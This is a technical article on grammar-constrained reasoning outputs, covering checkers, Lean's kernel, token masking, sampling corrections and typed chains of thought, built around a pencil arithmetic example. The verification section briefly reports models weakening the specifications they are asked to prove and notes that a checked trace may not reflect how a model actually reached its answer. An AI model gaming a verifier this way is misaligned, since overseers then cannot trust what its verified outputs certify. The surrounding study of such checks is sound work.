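# Grammars for structured reasoning outputs: having language models write programs that can be checked

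## What a grammar fixes and what a checker can confirm

Grammars for structured reasoning outputs are sets of rules that fix the form in which a language model writes its reasoning, so that a separate program can check it. The approach draws on formal language theory, in which rules define exactly which strings belong to a language, and on proof checking, in which a simple program tests an argument regardless of who or what produced it.

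A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues the text it is given. It works in tokens, which are single characters or short strings from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token, and software picks one according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until a special token ends the sequence. Users often ask for a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning in ordinary language before the answer, because it helps models with problems that take several steps. This procedure does not guarantee that the reasoning is correct. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one arithmetic slip or unstated assumption early in the chain can carry into later steps and produce a coherent-sounding argument for a wrong conclusion.

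Explanations in ordinary language are hard for a program to check. A model can instead write the steps behind its answer as an *explanation program*, which is a program, a proof or a set of formulas in a formal language. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) uses the term "programmatic verifier" for any external procedure that computes a judgement on a model's claim, such as a theorem prover, a game engine or the execution of code. A *checker* is a programmatic verifier that accepts or rejects an explanation program by fixed rules. What its acceptance confirms depends on which property those rules test, and a very small language is enough to show the differences.

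### A small language and one program in it

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) defines a grammar as a tuple G = (V, Σ, R, S). V is the set of non-terminal symbols, which are placeholders for kinds of phrase. Σ is the set of terminal symbols, the characters that appear in finished text. R is a set of production rules for replacing a placeholder with a sequence of symbols. S is the placeholder from which every derivation starts. The eight lines below define a language of arithmetic explanations, with a vertical bar between alternatives.

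```
Program → Step Program | answer(Name)
Step    → Name := Value;
Value   → given(Number) | Op(Name, Name) = Number
Op      → add | sub | mul
Name    → Letter | Letter Name
Letter  → a | b | … | z
Number  → Digit | Digit Number
Digit   → 0 | 1 | … | 9
```

V is the set of capitalised words, and S is Program. Σ consists of the lower-case letters, the digits and six punctuation marks; spaces and line breaks are only for readability. A program is a list of named steps followed by an answer. Each step either records a number from the question or applies an operation to two named steps and states the result.

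Suppose someone has three boxes of 12 pencils and gives 7 pencils away. How many are left? This program explains the answer, 29:

```
boxes := given(3);
each  := given(12);
away  := given(7);
total := mul(boxes, each) = 36;
left  := sub(total, away) = 29;
answer(left)
```

We show that the program belongs to the language by deriving it from S. If R contains a rule A → β, we can rewrite any sequence αAγ as αβγ. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, write this step as αAγ ⇒ αβγ and use ⇒* for any number of steps. The derivation of the pencil program is below, with dots in place of lines already complete.

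```
Program ⇒  Step Program
        ⇒  Name := Value; Program
        ⇒* boxes := Value; Program
        ⇒  boxes := given(Number); Program
        ⇒* boxes := given(3); Program
        ⇒* boxes := given(3); each := given(12); away := given(7); Program
        ⇒* … total := Op(Name, Name) = Number; Program
        ⇒* … total := mul(boxes, each) = 36; Program
        ⇒* … left := sub(total, away) = 29; Program
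        ⇒  … answer(Name)
        ⇒* … answer(left)
```

The language of the grammar is the set of all terminal strings that S can reach in this way, L(G) = {w ∈ Σ* | S ⇒* w}. A parser takes a finished string, looks for a derivation, and accepts the string if it finds one. The derivation also gives the string a structure, which lets later checks pick out the operation, the two operands and the stated result in each line.

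Every rule here has a single placeholder on its left, which makes the grammar context-free. The symbols around a placeholder don't affect what may replace it. This makes parsing fast, but it also limits what such a grammar can enforce.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Small changes to the pencil program separate four things that a reader might mean by calling an explanation "correct".

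| Changed line | Stated answer | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| `total := mul(boxes, each = 36;` | 29 | well-formed |
| `total := mul(boxes, packs) = 36;` | 29 | well-typed, with every name defined |
| `total := mul(boxes, each) = 38;` and then `left := sub(total, away) = 31;` | 31 | correctly executed |
| `left := add(total, away) = 43;` | 43 | right for the question |

A string is *well-formed* if the grammar derives it. Without the bracket, the program has no derivation, because the rule for Value requires a closing bracket after the second name and the parser finds an equals sign there. A program that parses has no half-finished steps or stray sentences, and a reviewer can tell which number belongs to which operation. Software can guarantee well-formedness in advance by blocking, as the model writes, any token that would break the grammar. This guarantee is modest. *Type-Constrained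 Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) found that when models wrote code in TypeScript, a programming language with a type system, only 6% of compilation errors on average were syntax errors, and the other 94% were failures of the type check.

The line that refers to `packs` shows why. No step defines `packs`, but the grammar still derives the line because the rule for Name allows any string of letters and cannot make the letters in one line depend on those in another. More generally, according to *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025), finite and pushdown automata, the abstract machines that grammar-enforcing software commonly uses, are too weak to enforce requirements that depend on context. Mündler and colleagues give a realistic example in which a program has a variable called `num` and the model continues the name to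 `number`, which passes a syntax check but fails a type check because the program never declares it.

To check names in the pencil language, the checker reads the program from the top and keeps a list of the names defined so far. It adds each name when its step is complete and rejects any step with an operand that is not yet on the list. This also rules out circular explanations, in which two results depend on each other, and the reviewer no longer has to trace where each quantity came from. Type checking adds nothing more because the language has only one type, number, but a richer version can also check units. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) attaches units to a very similar set of operations (add, sub, mul and div) and requires identical units in every addition, so a program that adds dollars to a count of objects fails.

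A program is *correctly executed* if each stated result is what the operation yields. The checker tests this by recomputing every line, so the reviewer doesn't have to check the arithmetic. In the program that gives 3 × 12 as 38, the next line correctly subtracts 7 from 38 to get 31. The checker therefore finds the error at the multiplication, where it began, rather than only in the final number. VeryTrace, the system of Zhong and colleagues, also keeps these tests separate. It first confirms that each step cites only premises established earlier, and later evaluates each calculation and compares the result with the value stated in the model's reasoning. A designer could prevent this kind of error by leaving out the stated results and having the checker compute them, but that would remove a useful signal, because a wrong product is a sign that the model's reasoning went wrong.

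These checks don't catch the mistake in the program that adds the 7. Its names are used correctly, 36 + 7 is 43, and checking units would not expose the mistake because both quantities are pencils. The program is not *right for the question*, but the checker cannot detect this because the question is outside the language and none of the checker's rules refer to it. A correct answer doesn't prove that a program is right for the question. A program consisting of `left := given(29);` and `answer(left)` passes every automatic check and gives the right answer, although 29 appears nowhere in the question. Someone still has to compare the given numbers and the choice of operations with the question.

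*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this failure from a benchmark of symbolic word problems. A man hires a vehicle and gets some hours free. He pays one price for the first paid hour and a multiple of that price for each later hour. The model, limited by a grammar to valid expressions, wrote one that charges the first paid hour's price for every hour, including the free ones.

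The share of programs that pass the mechanical checks but are still wrong varies with the task. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on writing TypeScript functions for the 159 problems of HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. With no grammar enforced and little randomness in the choice of tokens, 98.1% of the programs from Qwen-2.5-32B compiled and 82.3% passed all the tests, so at least 15.8% compiled but did the wrong thing. Qwen-2.5-32B is an old model, and the size of the gap may not carry over to newer ones. The benchmark also supplies expected outputs to test against, which a person with a new question doesn't have.

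Perrier's results are closer to the pencil example. He had GPT-5 write typed programs for school-level arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, then passed them through a filter. The filter accepted 514 runs, of which 471 had the right answer and 43 did not. It required only 80% of steps to meet their preconditions and 80% of operations to have consistent units, so some of those 43 may have contained faults that a stricter checker would catch. It also rejected 291 runs with correct answers.

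### Why a small checker is easier to trust

The checks on the pencil program would fit in a short script that a person could read in full, whereas nobody can read the roughly 32 billion parameters of Qwen-2.5-32B and work out what it will do with the next question. Proof assistants, systems in which people write mathematical proofs for a machine to check, aim to satisfy the de Bruijn criterion. *Generative Logic* (2025) defines this as the requirement that a small program can check the system's proofs independently. In the proof assistant Lean, this program is the kernel. According to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), the kernel is about 5,000 lines of C++, few enough to audit, and it only determines, by a deterministic procedure, whether a given proof proves a given statement. The paper treats everything that generates proofs as untrusted, including Lean's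 own proof-generating software, because the kernel checks every proof it receives.

This arrangement lets people use a model to find a proof, which is the hard part, without relying on the model's judgement. *Keel* (2026) presents a program for the Linux kernel that checks certificates. A certificate is evidence supplied with a claim so that a checker can confirm the claim without having to find the evidence itself. The paper's Lean proofs were developed with two AI tools, Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon, but their correctness does not depend on either tool, because "Lean checks every proof."

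Small checkers can still be wrong. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes a soundness bug as a fault in the kernel that allows someone to prove a false statement. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, cites invalid AI-generated proofs that Lean's kernel accepted in the summer of 2026, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The release notes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) list three soundness issues in the kernel, found through adversarial testing with AI, which the developers have since fixed.

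The objection is a good argument against claiming absolute certainty, but a weaker one for trusting a checker no more than a model. Developers can find and fix a fault in a few thousand lines of code, then recheck old proofs, and a second checker written by different programmers is unlikely to contain the same fault. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends independent checkers for high-risk cases. It also advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, which makes sense only because checking a proof does not require trusting its source.

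### Verification and audit

The Lean Language Reference also distinguishes between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem's statement means. Even a bug-free kernel would establish only whether the proof is valid. *Verification*, in this sense, means running a checker over an explanation program. The checker's rules are fixed, and the same program always gets the same verdict. In an *audit*, a person or another system examines the model's recorded reasoning for what the rules don't cover, such as whether the question mentions 12 pencils per box and whether giving pencils away calls for subtraction.

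Auditing six lines about pencils takes about as much effort as solving the problem, so verification saves very little. It saves much more when a short statement has a very long proof. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about all of xv6, a small operating system kernel. The researchers completed it in 102 days with the help of AI agents. They did not have to inspect the proofs, because the proof assistant Rocq checked them, but they did have to trust Rocq and their own formal description of the hardware. They also had to make sure that the top-level theorem was meaningful, because the proof establishes only that theorem, not a general claim that xv6 is free of bugs.

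In that project, people planned the overall work in detail and were heavily involved in designing the specifications. A proof gives less assurance when the model also writes the statement being proved. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) observes that a verified program then certifies whatever the model chose to state, and that weakened specifications occur in practice. The program that simply declares 29 as given exploits the same loophole. The paper proposes auditing the submitted program and letting the audit override the verifier. The result then depends on the quality of the auditor, and if the auditor is another language model, its judgement has none of the transparency that made the small checker attractive.

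### Three views and the questions that divide them

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's reasoning to put under a grammar. Perrier would put every step into a checkable language, so that each step receives a type and the checker can trace data from premises to conclusion. Banerjee and colleagues would let the model reason freely in ordinary language and apply the grammar only to the final program or expression. They argue that a restrictive grammar leaves no room for the intermediate work. Zhong and colleagues take a mixed approach. They translate the whole chain of thought into a structured form, check references and calculations by machine, and have a language model audit the inferences that no mechanical rule covers.

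Which view looks best depends on four questions. The first is whether writing in a fixed format makes models reason worse. If it does, that is the biggest problem for those who want every step in the format. The second is how much a formal language can express before some of its checks become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always settles them in finite time. This matters because reasoning that does not fit the language has to go unchecked or to an auditor. The third is whether the program matches the question. All three approaches have to translate ordinary language into a formal one at some point, and the checker will accept 43 pencils if the translation is wrong. The fourth is whether a checked program shows how the model reached its answer. Perrier argues that a well-typed trace is strong evidence that it does, but the model could have written a valid derivation of 29 after reaching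 29 some other way.

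## How a model is made to follow a grammar

A user can describe the pencil language in the prompt, but the model may not comply. Constrained decoding changes how software picks each token, without changing the model's parameters, so that the model can never finish a string outside the grammar.

### One token at a time

At each step the model reads the text so far, y, and computes a score ℓ(v), called a logit, for every token v in its vocabulary V. Without a grammar, software turns these scores into probabilities, p(v | y) = exp ℓ(v) / Σ exp ℓ(w), where the sum runs over every token w in V, and then draws a token. Constrained decoding adds an incremental parser, which reads each token as the model writes it and keeps track of what the grammar allows next. Before each draw, the parser finds the admissible tokens, meaning those after which some further string z could still complete the text:

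```
A(y) = { v ∈ V : y v z ∈ L(G) for some string z }
```

The software sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which gives it probability zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write the result as follows, where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

```
q(v | y) = p(v | y) · 1[v ∈ A(y)]  /  Σ p(w | y) over all w in A(y)
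```

This operation is called masking, and the list of ones and zeros is the token mask. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) defines the mask so that it allows the token that ends the text only if the text so far is a complete string of the language. Every output that ends with this token therefore parses.

Masking would have prevented the malformed line `total := mul(boxes, each = 36;`. Suppose after `each` the model gives probability 0.6 to a closing bracket, 0.3 to an equals sign and 0.1 to the letter `s`. The grammar doesn't allow an equals sign there, so the mask removes it, and rescaling gives 0.86 to the bracket and 0.14 to the letter. The mask keeps the letter even though no step defines `eachs`, because it enforces only the grammar.

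The guarantee covers only outputs that reach the end token. The rule for Name allows names of any length, so a model could keep adding letters until the software stops it at a length limit, and the truncated text would not parse.

### Why nesting needs a stack

The pencil language is regular, so a finite automaton can recognise it. Such a machine has a fixed number of states and no other memory. One state might stand for "inside the name of the first operand" and another for "after the equals sign, before the first digit". Each character moves the machine to its next state, and that state alone determines what may come next.

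Suppose we now let an operand be another operation, so that one step can read `left := sub(mul(boxes, each), away) = 29;`. After `mul(boxes, each)`, the next character must be a comma if the multiplication is the first operand of another operation, and an equals sign if it stands alone. The parser must therefore keep track of the operations that enclose the multiplication, and these can be nested to any depth. An automaton with 50 states cannot do this, because among 51 different depths at least two must lead to the same state. The automaton will then accept the same closing brackets at both depths, although each depth needs a different number of brackets.

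A pushdown automaton solves the problem by adding a stack. When an operation opens, the automaton puts a record of where to resume on top of the stack. When the operation closes, the automaton removes that record and continues from that point.

The model's tokens also don't line up with the symbols of the grammar. One token may contain `))` or `);`, and another only the first half of `given`. Park and colleagues call this token misalignment and describe it as the main source of complexity in software of this kind. In the nested language, the token `))` is allowed after `sub(away, mul(boxes, each`, where two brackets are open, but not after `mul(boxes, each`, where only one is. The parser must check every character of a token, and whether the token is allowed can depend on entries deep in the stack.

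Most practical parsers also use a lexer, a first pass that groups characters into units such as names, numbers and operators. This can go wrong where two units share characters. In the Java type `List<List<T>>`, a lexer that always takes the longest match reads the final `>>` as the right-shift operator, but the parser needs two closing brackets. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can't handle this case. The designer of a small explanation language can avoid the problem by choosing symbols that never run together this way.

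### What the mask costs

The simplest way to compute a mask is to run the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 has one of 262,000 (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*), so a 500-token program could require tens of millions of checks. Faster engines do part of this work in advance, once for each combination of grammar and vocabulary.

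Park and colleagues measured this trade-off for three engines, including their own, GreatGramma. They wrote five programs by hand in each of several programming languages and timed how long each engine took to compute the mask at every token. The table shows their averages for a simplified Java grammar and Llama 3's vocabulary. We calculated the last column from the other two.

| Engine | Preprocessing | Time per token | Total for one 500-token program |
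|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 2.5 seconds | 13.7 seconds | 114 minutes |
| SynCode | 2,294 seconds | 0.049 seconds | 39 minutes |
| GreatGramma | 167 seconds | 0.025 seconds | 3 minutes |

Outlines checks tokens while the model writes, so it starts almost at once but then becomes unusably slow. SynCode builds a table of every sequence of grammar symbols up to a fixed length. GreatGramma's table is smaller because it contains only sequences that some token in the vocabulary can produce. SynCode also wrongly blocked valid tokens in the Go grammar, and a fourth engine, XGrammar, failed on all the grammars in the test. When an engine wrongly blocks a token, the output still parses, so the user gets no sign that the model was prevented from writing the program it would otherwise have written.

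These measurements date from 2025, and engines have improved since. *XGrammar* (2024) introduced a split between tokens that the engine can accept or reject in advance and tokens, such as `))`, that it must check against the parser's stack as the model writes. Parser stack classification, a 2026 method, removes those later checks. For each token, it builds a finite automaton that reads the stack and accepts it if and only if the grammar allows that token next. It then merges these automata into one that sorts every possible stack into a finite number of classes, each with a precomputed mask. At each step, the engine reads the stack once and looks up the mask, regardless of the vocabulary's size.

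Li and colleagues report that this computes masks up to 700 times faster than earlier methods for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON, a common format for structured data. Overall generation speed came close to that of unconstrained decoding. Preprocessing can take a long time for complex grammars, so they advise users to reuse other people's preprocessing results when possible, and otherwise to estimate first whether they will generate enough text to make up for the preprocessing time.

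Preprocessing helps less when the grammar changes with every request, as is common in software agents. These agents use a model to call external tools, and each tool has a JSON schema that describes the fields and types its input may contain. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine for this case. The engine reuses masks for parts that recur in different grammars and computes many of the others only when the model reaches them. The paper reports that it prepares grammars more than six times faster than earlier engines and adds almost no time to generation. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) also describes its overhead as negligible for simple grammars such as those for JSON schemas.

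XGrammar-2 can also switch a grammar on and off within one output. The model writes freely until it produces a registered tag, such as the opening of a call to a particular tool. The engine then applies that tool's grammar until the call is complete. The same mechanism could be used to let a model reason in ordinary language and constrain only the final program.

How a designer writes the grammar can also affect speed. Two grammars for the same language give the same masks, because the admissible tokens depend only on L(G), but one can require much more parsing work than the other. The pencil language builds numbers one digit at a time with the rule `Number → Digit | Digit Number`. The rule `Number → Digit | Number Number` would allow the same numbers, but a parser could then split 128 into 1 and 28 or into 12 and 8, and a ten-digit number would have 4,862 derivations.

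Alpay and Senturk analyse a pair of grammars with this structure. A parser that records every possible split must add t(t − 1)/2 splits when it reads character t, or 4,950 at the hundredth, whereas the digit-by-digit rule needs only constant work per character. Their proof applies to engines that record all derivations, and an engine that only needs a mask could avoid some of this work. Still, designers lose nothing by writing rules that build lists and numbers one item at a time.

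### How masking changes the model's probabilities

The mask records whether a token can lead to a valid string, but not how likely the model is to write a valid string after that token, so masking changes the relative probabilities of valid outputs. Suppose the model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Each has exactly one valid continuation, and the model gives it probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B.

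Both first tokens are admissible, so masking leaves their probabilities at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. After A, the mask forces a continuation to which the model assigns a probability of only 0.1. Without the mask, the model would produce the valid string that starts with A with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the one that starts with B with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Dividing each by their sum, 0.42, gives their probabilities given that the output is valid, which are about 0.14 for A and 0.86 for B. Masking produces the A string with probability 0.6, more than four times as often as it should.

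Let h(y) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from text y, ends with a valid string. Alpay and Senturk show that the correct probability of the next token v is p(v | y) · h(yv) / h(y). The masked probability equals this for every token only if h(yv) is the same for all admissible tokens. Masking therefore distorts the probabilities little when all admissible tokens are about equally likely to lead to a valid ending, but it can distort them a lot when a high-probability token leads to text that the grammar forbids.

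The distribution without this distortion is called the grammar-aligned target. For a complete string x, it is proportional to p(x) · 1[x ∈ L(G)]. It keeps the model's relative probabilities of valid strings and gives all other strings probability zero. Turning these values into probabilities requires dividing by their sum over the whole language. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) notes that this sum is usually intractable. Even the pencil language contains infinitely many programs. Computing h at each step is no easier, because it requires a similar sum over all possible continuations.

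The target follows the model's probabilities even when they favour a wrong program. Suppose A is `mul(`, after which the model would usually write a plain number as an operand, which the grammar forbids, and B is the start of `given(36)`. Sampling from the target would then favour the program that skips the multiplication. Matching the target removes an error that the mask introduced, but it does not necessarily make the program right for the question.

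One exact method is to let the model write freely, discard invalid outputs and keep the first valid one, but this is wasteful. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for SQLite, a database program, only 2 of 500 samples fitted their grammar. At that rate, each valid script would take about 250 attempts. Three families of methods try to get close to the target with less waste.

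**Adaptive sampling** learns from the tokens that the mask blocked. One method, ASAp, first assumes that every admissible token leads to a valid string with probability 1, then lowers these estimates as it generates samples. In our example, the first sample that begins with A shows that 90% of the probability after A lies on blocked tokens, so the estimate for A falls from 1 to 0.1. The next sample then begins with A with probability 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40) = 0.13. Once a sample has begun with B, the estimate for B falls to 0.9 and the probability of A reaches the correct 0.14. Real languages have far more branches, and Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. On the SQLite task, 100 ASAp samples were further from the target than samples from ordinary masking.

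**Markov chain Monte Carlo** starts from one masked output and repeatedly proposes changes to it. In their version, the software cuts the current string w at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest under the mask, which gives a new valid string w′. It accepts the change with probability

```
min{ 1,  p(w′) · q(w | w′)  /  ( p(w) · q(w′ | w) ) }
```

where q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ from w. The intractable sum would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. If the software always rewrites the whole string in our example, it accepts every move from A to B but only one in nine from B to A. The probability of A falls from 0.60 to 0.39 after one step, 0.27 after two and 0.14 after ten.

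In benchmark tasks, ten steps of this full-rewrite version brought samples about five times closer to the target than masking did, as measured approximately by KL divergence. In a practical test, the outputs served as starting inputs for a program that searches SQLite for bugs. The search covered 33.7% of the software's branches with inputs from the best Monte Carlo variant, compared with 28.3% with inputs from masking. The variant that did best in this test was not the one closest to the target, so closeness is an imperfect guide to usefulness. The experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters, and each extra step takes up to one more full generation.

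**Sequential Monte Carlo** develops many partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. The software extends each particle under the mask and gives it a weight, which it multiplies at every step by the total probability that the model gave to admissible tokens before masking. With 100 particles in our example, about 60 begin with A and end with weight 0.1 each, and 40 begin with B and end with weight 0.9 each. The A particles then have 6 of the total weight of 42, which is again 0.14. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the software resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low weights. *GrammarRL* (2026) resamples when the effective number of particles, which decreases as the weights become more unequal, falls below a third of the actual number.

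*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the resulting estimate as consistent but biased. It approaches the target as the number of particles grows, but is slightly off on average for any fixed number. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) reports that better approximations of the target accompanied better task results. This is some evidence that the distortion matters in practice, though how a fixed format affects a model's reasoning is a wider question.

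### Models that do not write from left to right

The methods described so far assume that the model adds tokens at the end of the text. A diffusion language model instead starts with blank positions and fills them over several rounds, in any order. It might write `= 36;` before it has chosen the operands. Ordinary parsers can't process text with blanks in it, so they can't determine which tokens the grammar allows.

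An earlier method by Mündler and colleagues describes the partial text as a pattern and checks whether any string in the grammar fits it. To keep the check manageable, it treats each gap as able to hold any number of tokens. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this fails. A model writing C++ may have written `for (` and then propose a closing bracket after a one-token gap. A `for` statement of this kind needs two semicolons between the brackets, which typically take two tokens. The method accepts the bracket anyway, and the model can no longer finish a valid program.

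LAVE relies on a diffusion model's ability to predict probabilities for all blank positions at once. When the model proposes a token, the software fills the blanks before it ten times, each time drawing from these predictions. An ordinary parser then checks each result, and the software accepts the token if at least one can still be extended into a valid string. A preliminary test used the beginnings of correct C++ programs, with about a fifth of the tokens blanked out. Ten draws were enough to find a valid filling in 98.1% of cases for one model and 97.3% for another. In the remaining cases, the method would wrongly reject a good token, and the model would have to propose something else. After five rejections in a row, the software inserts the last filling that passed the check so the model does not get stuck.

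LLaDA-8B's first attempts at C++ programming problems parsed 74.2% of the time with no constraint, 86.1% with the earlier method and 90.9% with LAVE. When Zhang and colleagues forced the model to write from left to right under an ordinary mask, only 66.3% of its programs parsed, fewer than with no constraint. In one case they examined, a model forced to write in order repeated the same `if` statement until it reached the length limit, so the program was never finished even though the mask had kept every prefix valid.

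### Where the grammar comes from

All these methods need a grammar, and many specialised languages have no public one. In *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees*, Cheang, Hulette and colleagues (2026) found at least 59 specialised languages in the interfaces of Amazon Web Services. Their agent, Autogrammar, learns a grammar from documentation and from logs of queries that a service accepted or rejected.

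In each round, a language model chooses from a fixed list of actions. It can propose a grammar, test it against the logged queries, add or remove test queries, generate new ones to probe suspected flaws, or return its final grammar. Formal rules limit these choices. For example, the model may not test the same grammar twice unless the test data have changed, and no action gives it access to the queries held back for the final evaluation.

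For the query language of Amazon's CloudWatch logging service, the team had 41,183 logged queries, of which 1,016 were invalid. On unseen queries, Autogrammar reached a precision of 0.999 and a recall of 0.555. Precision here appears to mean the share of rejected queries that were invalid, because a competing method whose grammar rejected nearly everything scored 0.025, about the share of invalid queries in the data. If so, the learned grammar almost never blocks a valid query but lets through nearly half of the invalid ones. For masking, a grammar that is too loose is better than one that is too strict, because it leaves errors for a later check instead of making correct programs impossible to write.

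The logs mattered much more than the documentation. In runs limited to two hours, precision for the same language was 0.988 without documentation and 0.113 without logs. This is a problem for anyone designing a new explanation language who has no logs yet, although they can write the grammar themselves.

Cheang and colleagues also tested whether the learned grammar helps models write queries. Six models attempted ten tasks 100 times each. A checker rejected finished queries that did not parse, and the model could then try again, up to five attempts in all. The experiment did not use masking. The share of queries that ran without an error rose significantly on eight of the ten tasks, though a query that runs may still return the wrong result. The learned grammar did at least as well as one that Amazon maintains professionally.

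### Masking compared with prompting, retrying and fine-tuning

Masking adds less when the model already knows the language well. With no grammar enforced, 98.1% of the TypeScript programs written by Qwen-2.5-32B compiled. Masking helped far more with the SQLite scripts, but that comparison is unfair to prompting, because the grammar required a line setting a time limit and the prompt did not ask for it. A prompt that stated the rule would probably have done better, although it could not have guaranteed a valid script.

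Retrying until an output parses avoids the distortion that masking causes. A model that writes valid programs 98% of the time rarely needs a second attempt, so masking adds little beyond a guarantee that the output parses. On the SQLite task, where only 0.4% of outputs are valid, five attempts would produce a valid program only about 2% of the time, so some form of masking is the practical choice.

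Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the language, makes valid strings more likely but also gives no guarantee. It needs examples and has to be repeated when the language changes, whereas masking needs only a new grammar. The few available comparisons favour constraints. Cheang and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which models with a grammar tailored to each input matched models fine-tuned for the task. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* reports that its method, which can enforce conditions on meaning as well as form, let smaller models outperform larger and fine-tuned ones. Both results involve models that are now old. Prompting or fine-tuning can also be combined with masking. If either makes nearly every path lead to a valid string, h is close to 1 for every likely token and the mask distorts very little.

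The choice also depends on access to the model. Masking requires the model's scores at every step, or at least a way to change them before the software picks a token. People who run an open-weight model themselves can do this, and Li and colleagues have built XGrammar-2 into vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. People who use a model through a company's interface can mask only if the company offers it, and only with the kinds of grammar or schema that the interface accepts. Otherwise, they can put the grammar in the prompt, parse the finished text and ask the model again if parsing fails.

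## The case for writing every reasoning step in a checkable language

If the pencil program consisted only of `answer(29)`, a checker could confirm only that the line parses. When the model writes out every step, the checker can also locate errors, and software can withhold an answer that no valid steps support, without requiring the user to trust the model.

### Proof-carrying code and the Curry-Howard correspondence

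The idea is older than language models. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code as a way for an operating system's kernel to run programs from untrusted sources. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and whoever supplies a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. The kernel checks the proof before running the program.

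In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, a fixed procedure turns the program into a logical formula which, if provable, guarantees that the program is safe. The supplier looks for a proof, which may take a long time and need human help. The host only has to recompute the formula and check the proof, which is quick. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, the check usually fails. If it still succeeds, the program is still safe, so the host doesn't need to know who wrote it.

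The guarantee covers only what the policy requires. Necula's main example is a hand-written function that adds up the integers in a list. The proof shows that the function reads only permitted memory and, if it finishes, returns an integer. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy the same policy.

Necula notes an analogy between safety proofs and types. The Curry-Howard correspondence makes the link exact for certain formal systems, in which a proposition is a type and a proof of the proposition is a program of that type. For example, if P is "the parcel holds three boxes of 12 pencils" and Q is "the parcel holds 36 pencils", a proof of "if P then Q" is a function f of type P → Q, which turns any evidence for P into evidence for Q. If p is evidence for P, then f(p) has type Q, which corresponds to inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P. If r is only evidence that the parcel weighs 36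 grams, f(r) fails the type check, just as the argument would fail. Proof assistants such as Lean use this correspondence to check a proof by checking its type.

### Typing the pencil problem

Perrier applies the correspondence to a model's chain of thought. His *rule schemas* give each kind of step a type, where ℚ stands for the rational numbers:

```
Extract-Number : String → ℚ
Compute-Add    : ℚ × ℚ → ℚ
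Compute-Mul    : ℚ × ℚ → ℚ
Assume         : Proposition → Hypothesis
Therefore      : ℚ → Answer
```

The arithmetic types are very weak propositions. The type ℚ × ℚ → ℚ means only that one can produce a number from two numbers, so addition, multiplication and a function that always returns 0 all prove it. Perrier's unit rules matter because the types rule out so little. They require numbers being added to have the same unit, make dollars the unit of anything multiplied by dollars, and forbid division by dollars.

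GPT-5 writes each program as structured data with premises, operations and an answer. Software then turns it into text by fixed rules. In this format, the pencil problem looks like this:

```
Premise v1: 3 [count]
Premise v2: 12 [count]
Premise v3: 7 [count]
t1: 3 × 12 = 36 [count]
t2: 36 − 7 = 29 [count]
Therefore: 29 [count]
```

The software builds a *typed reasoning graph* from the program, with one kind of node for values and another for operations. Here, arrows run from 3 and 12 to the multiplication and on to 36, then from 36 and 7 to the subtraction and on to 29. It then calculates several measures from the graph.

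| Measure | What it records | Pencil program |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of steps that the software could type and add to the graph | 2/2 |
| Evidence validity rate | Share of steps whose preconditions hold, such as two numbers for an addition | 2/2 |
| Unit validity ratio | Share of operations with consistent units | 2/2 |
| Path existence | 1 if a typed path leads from the premises to the answer, otherwise 0 | 1 |

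A program must pass a gate to count as certified. The relaxed gate requires a path and an evidence validity rate of at least 0.30. The strict gate requires a path, numerical consistency, and at least 0.80 for both evidence and unit validity. The paper also gives a general criterion with different thresholds, but its main results use these two gates. For each question, the software discards the runs that fail the gate and returns the most common answer among the rest. If no run passes, it gives no answer.

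The pencil program passes both gates. The table shows what happens if we change it, assuming numerical consistency means that each stated result matches its operation.

| Change to the program | Relaxed gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| State 3 × 12 as 38 and answer 31 | passes | fails |
| Label the 7 as dollars | passes | fails |
| Add the 7 and answer 43 | passes | passes |

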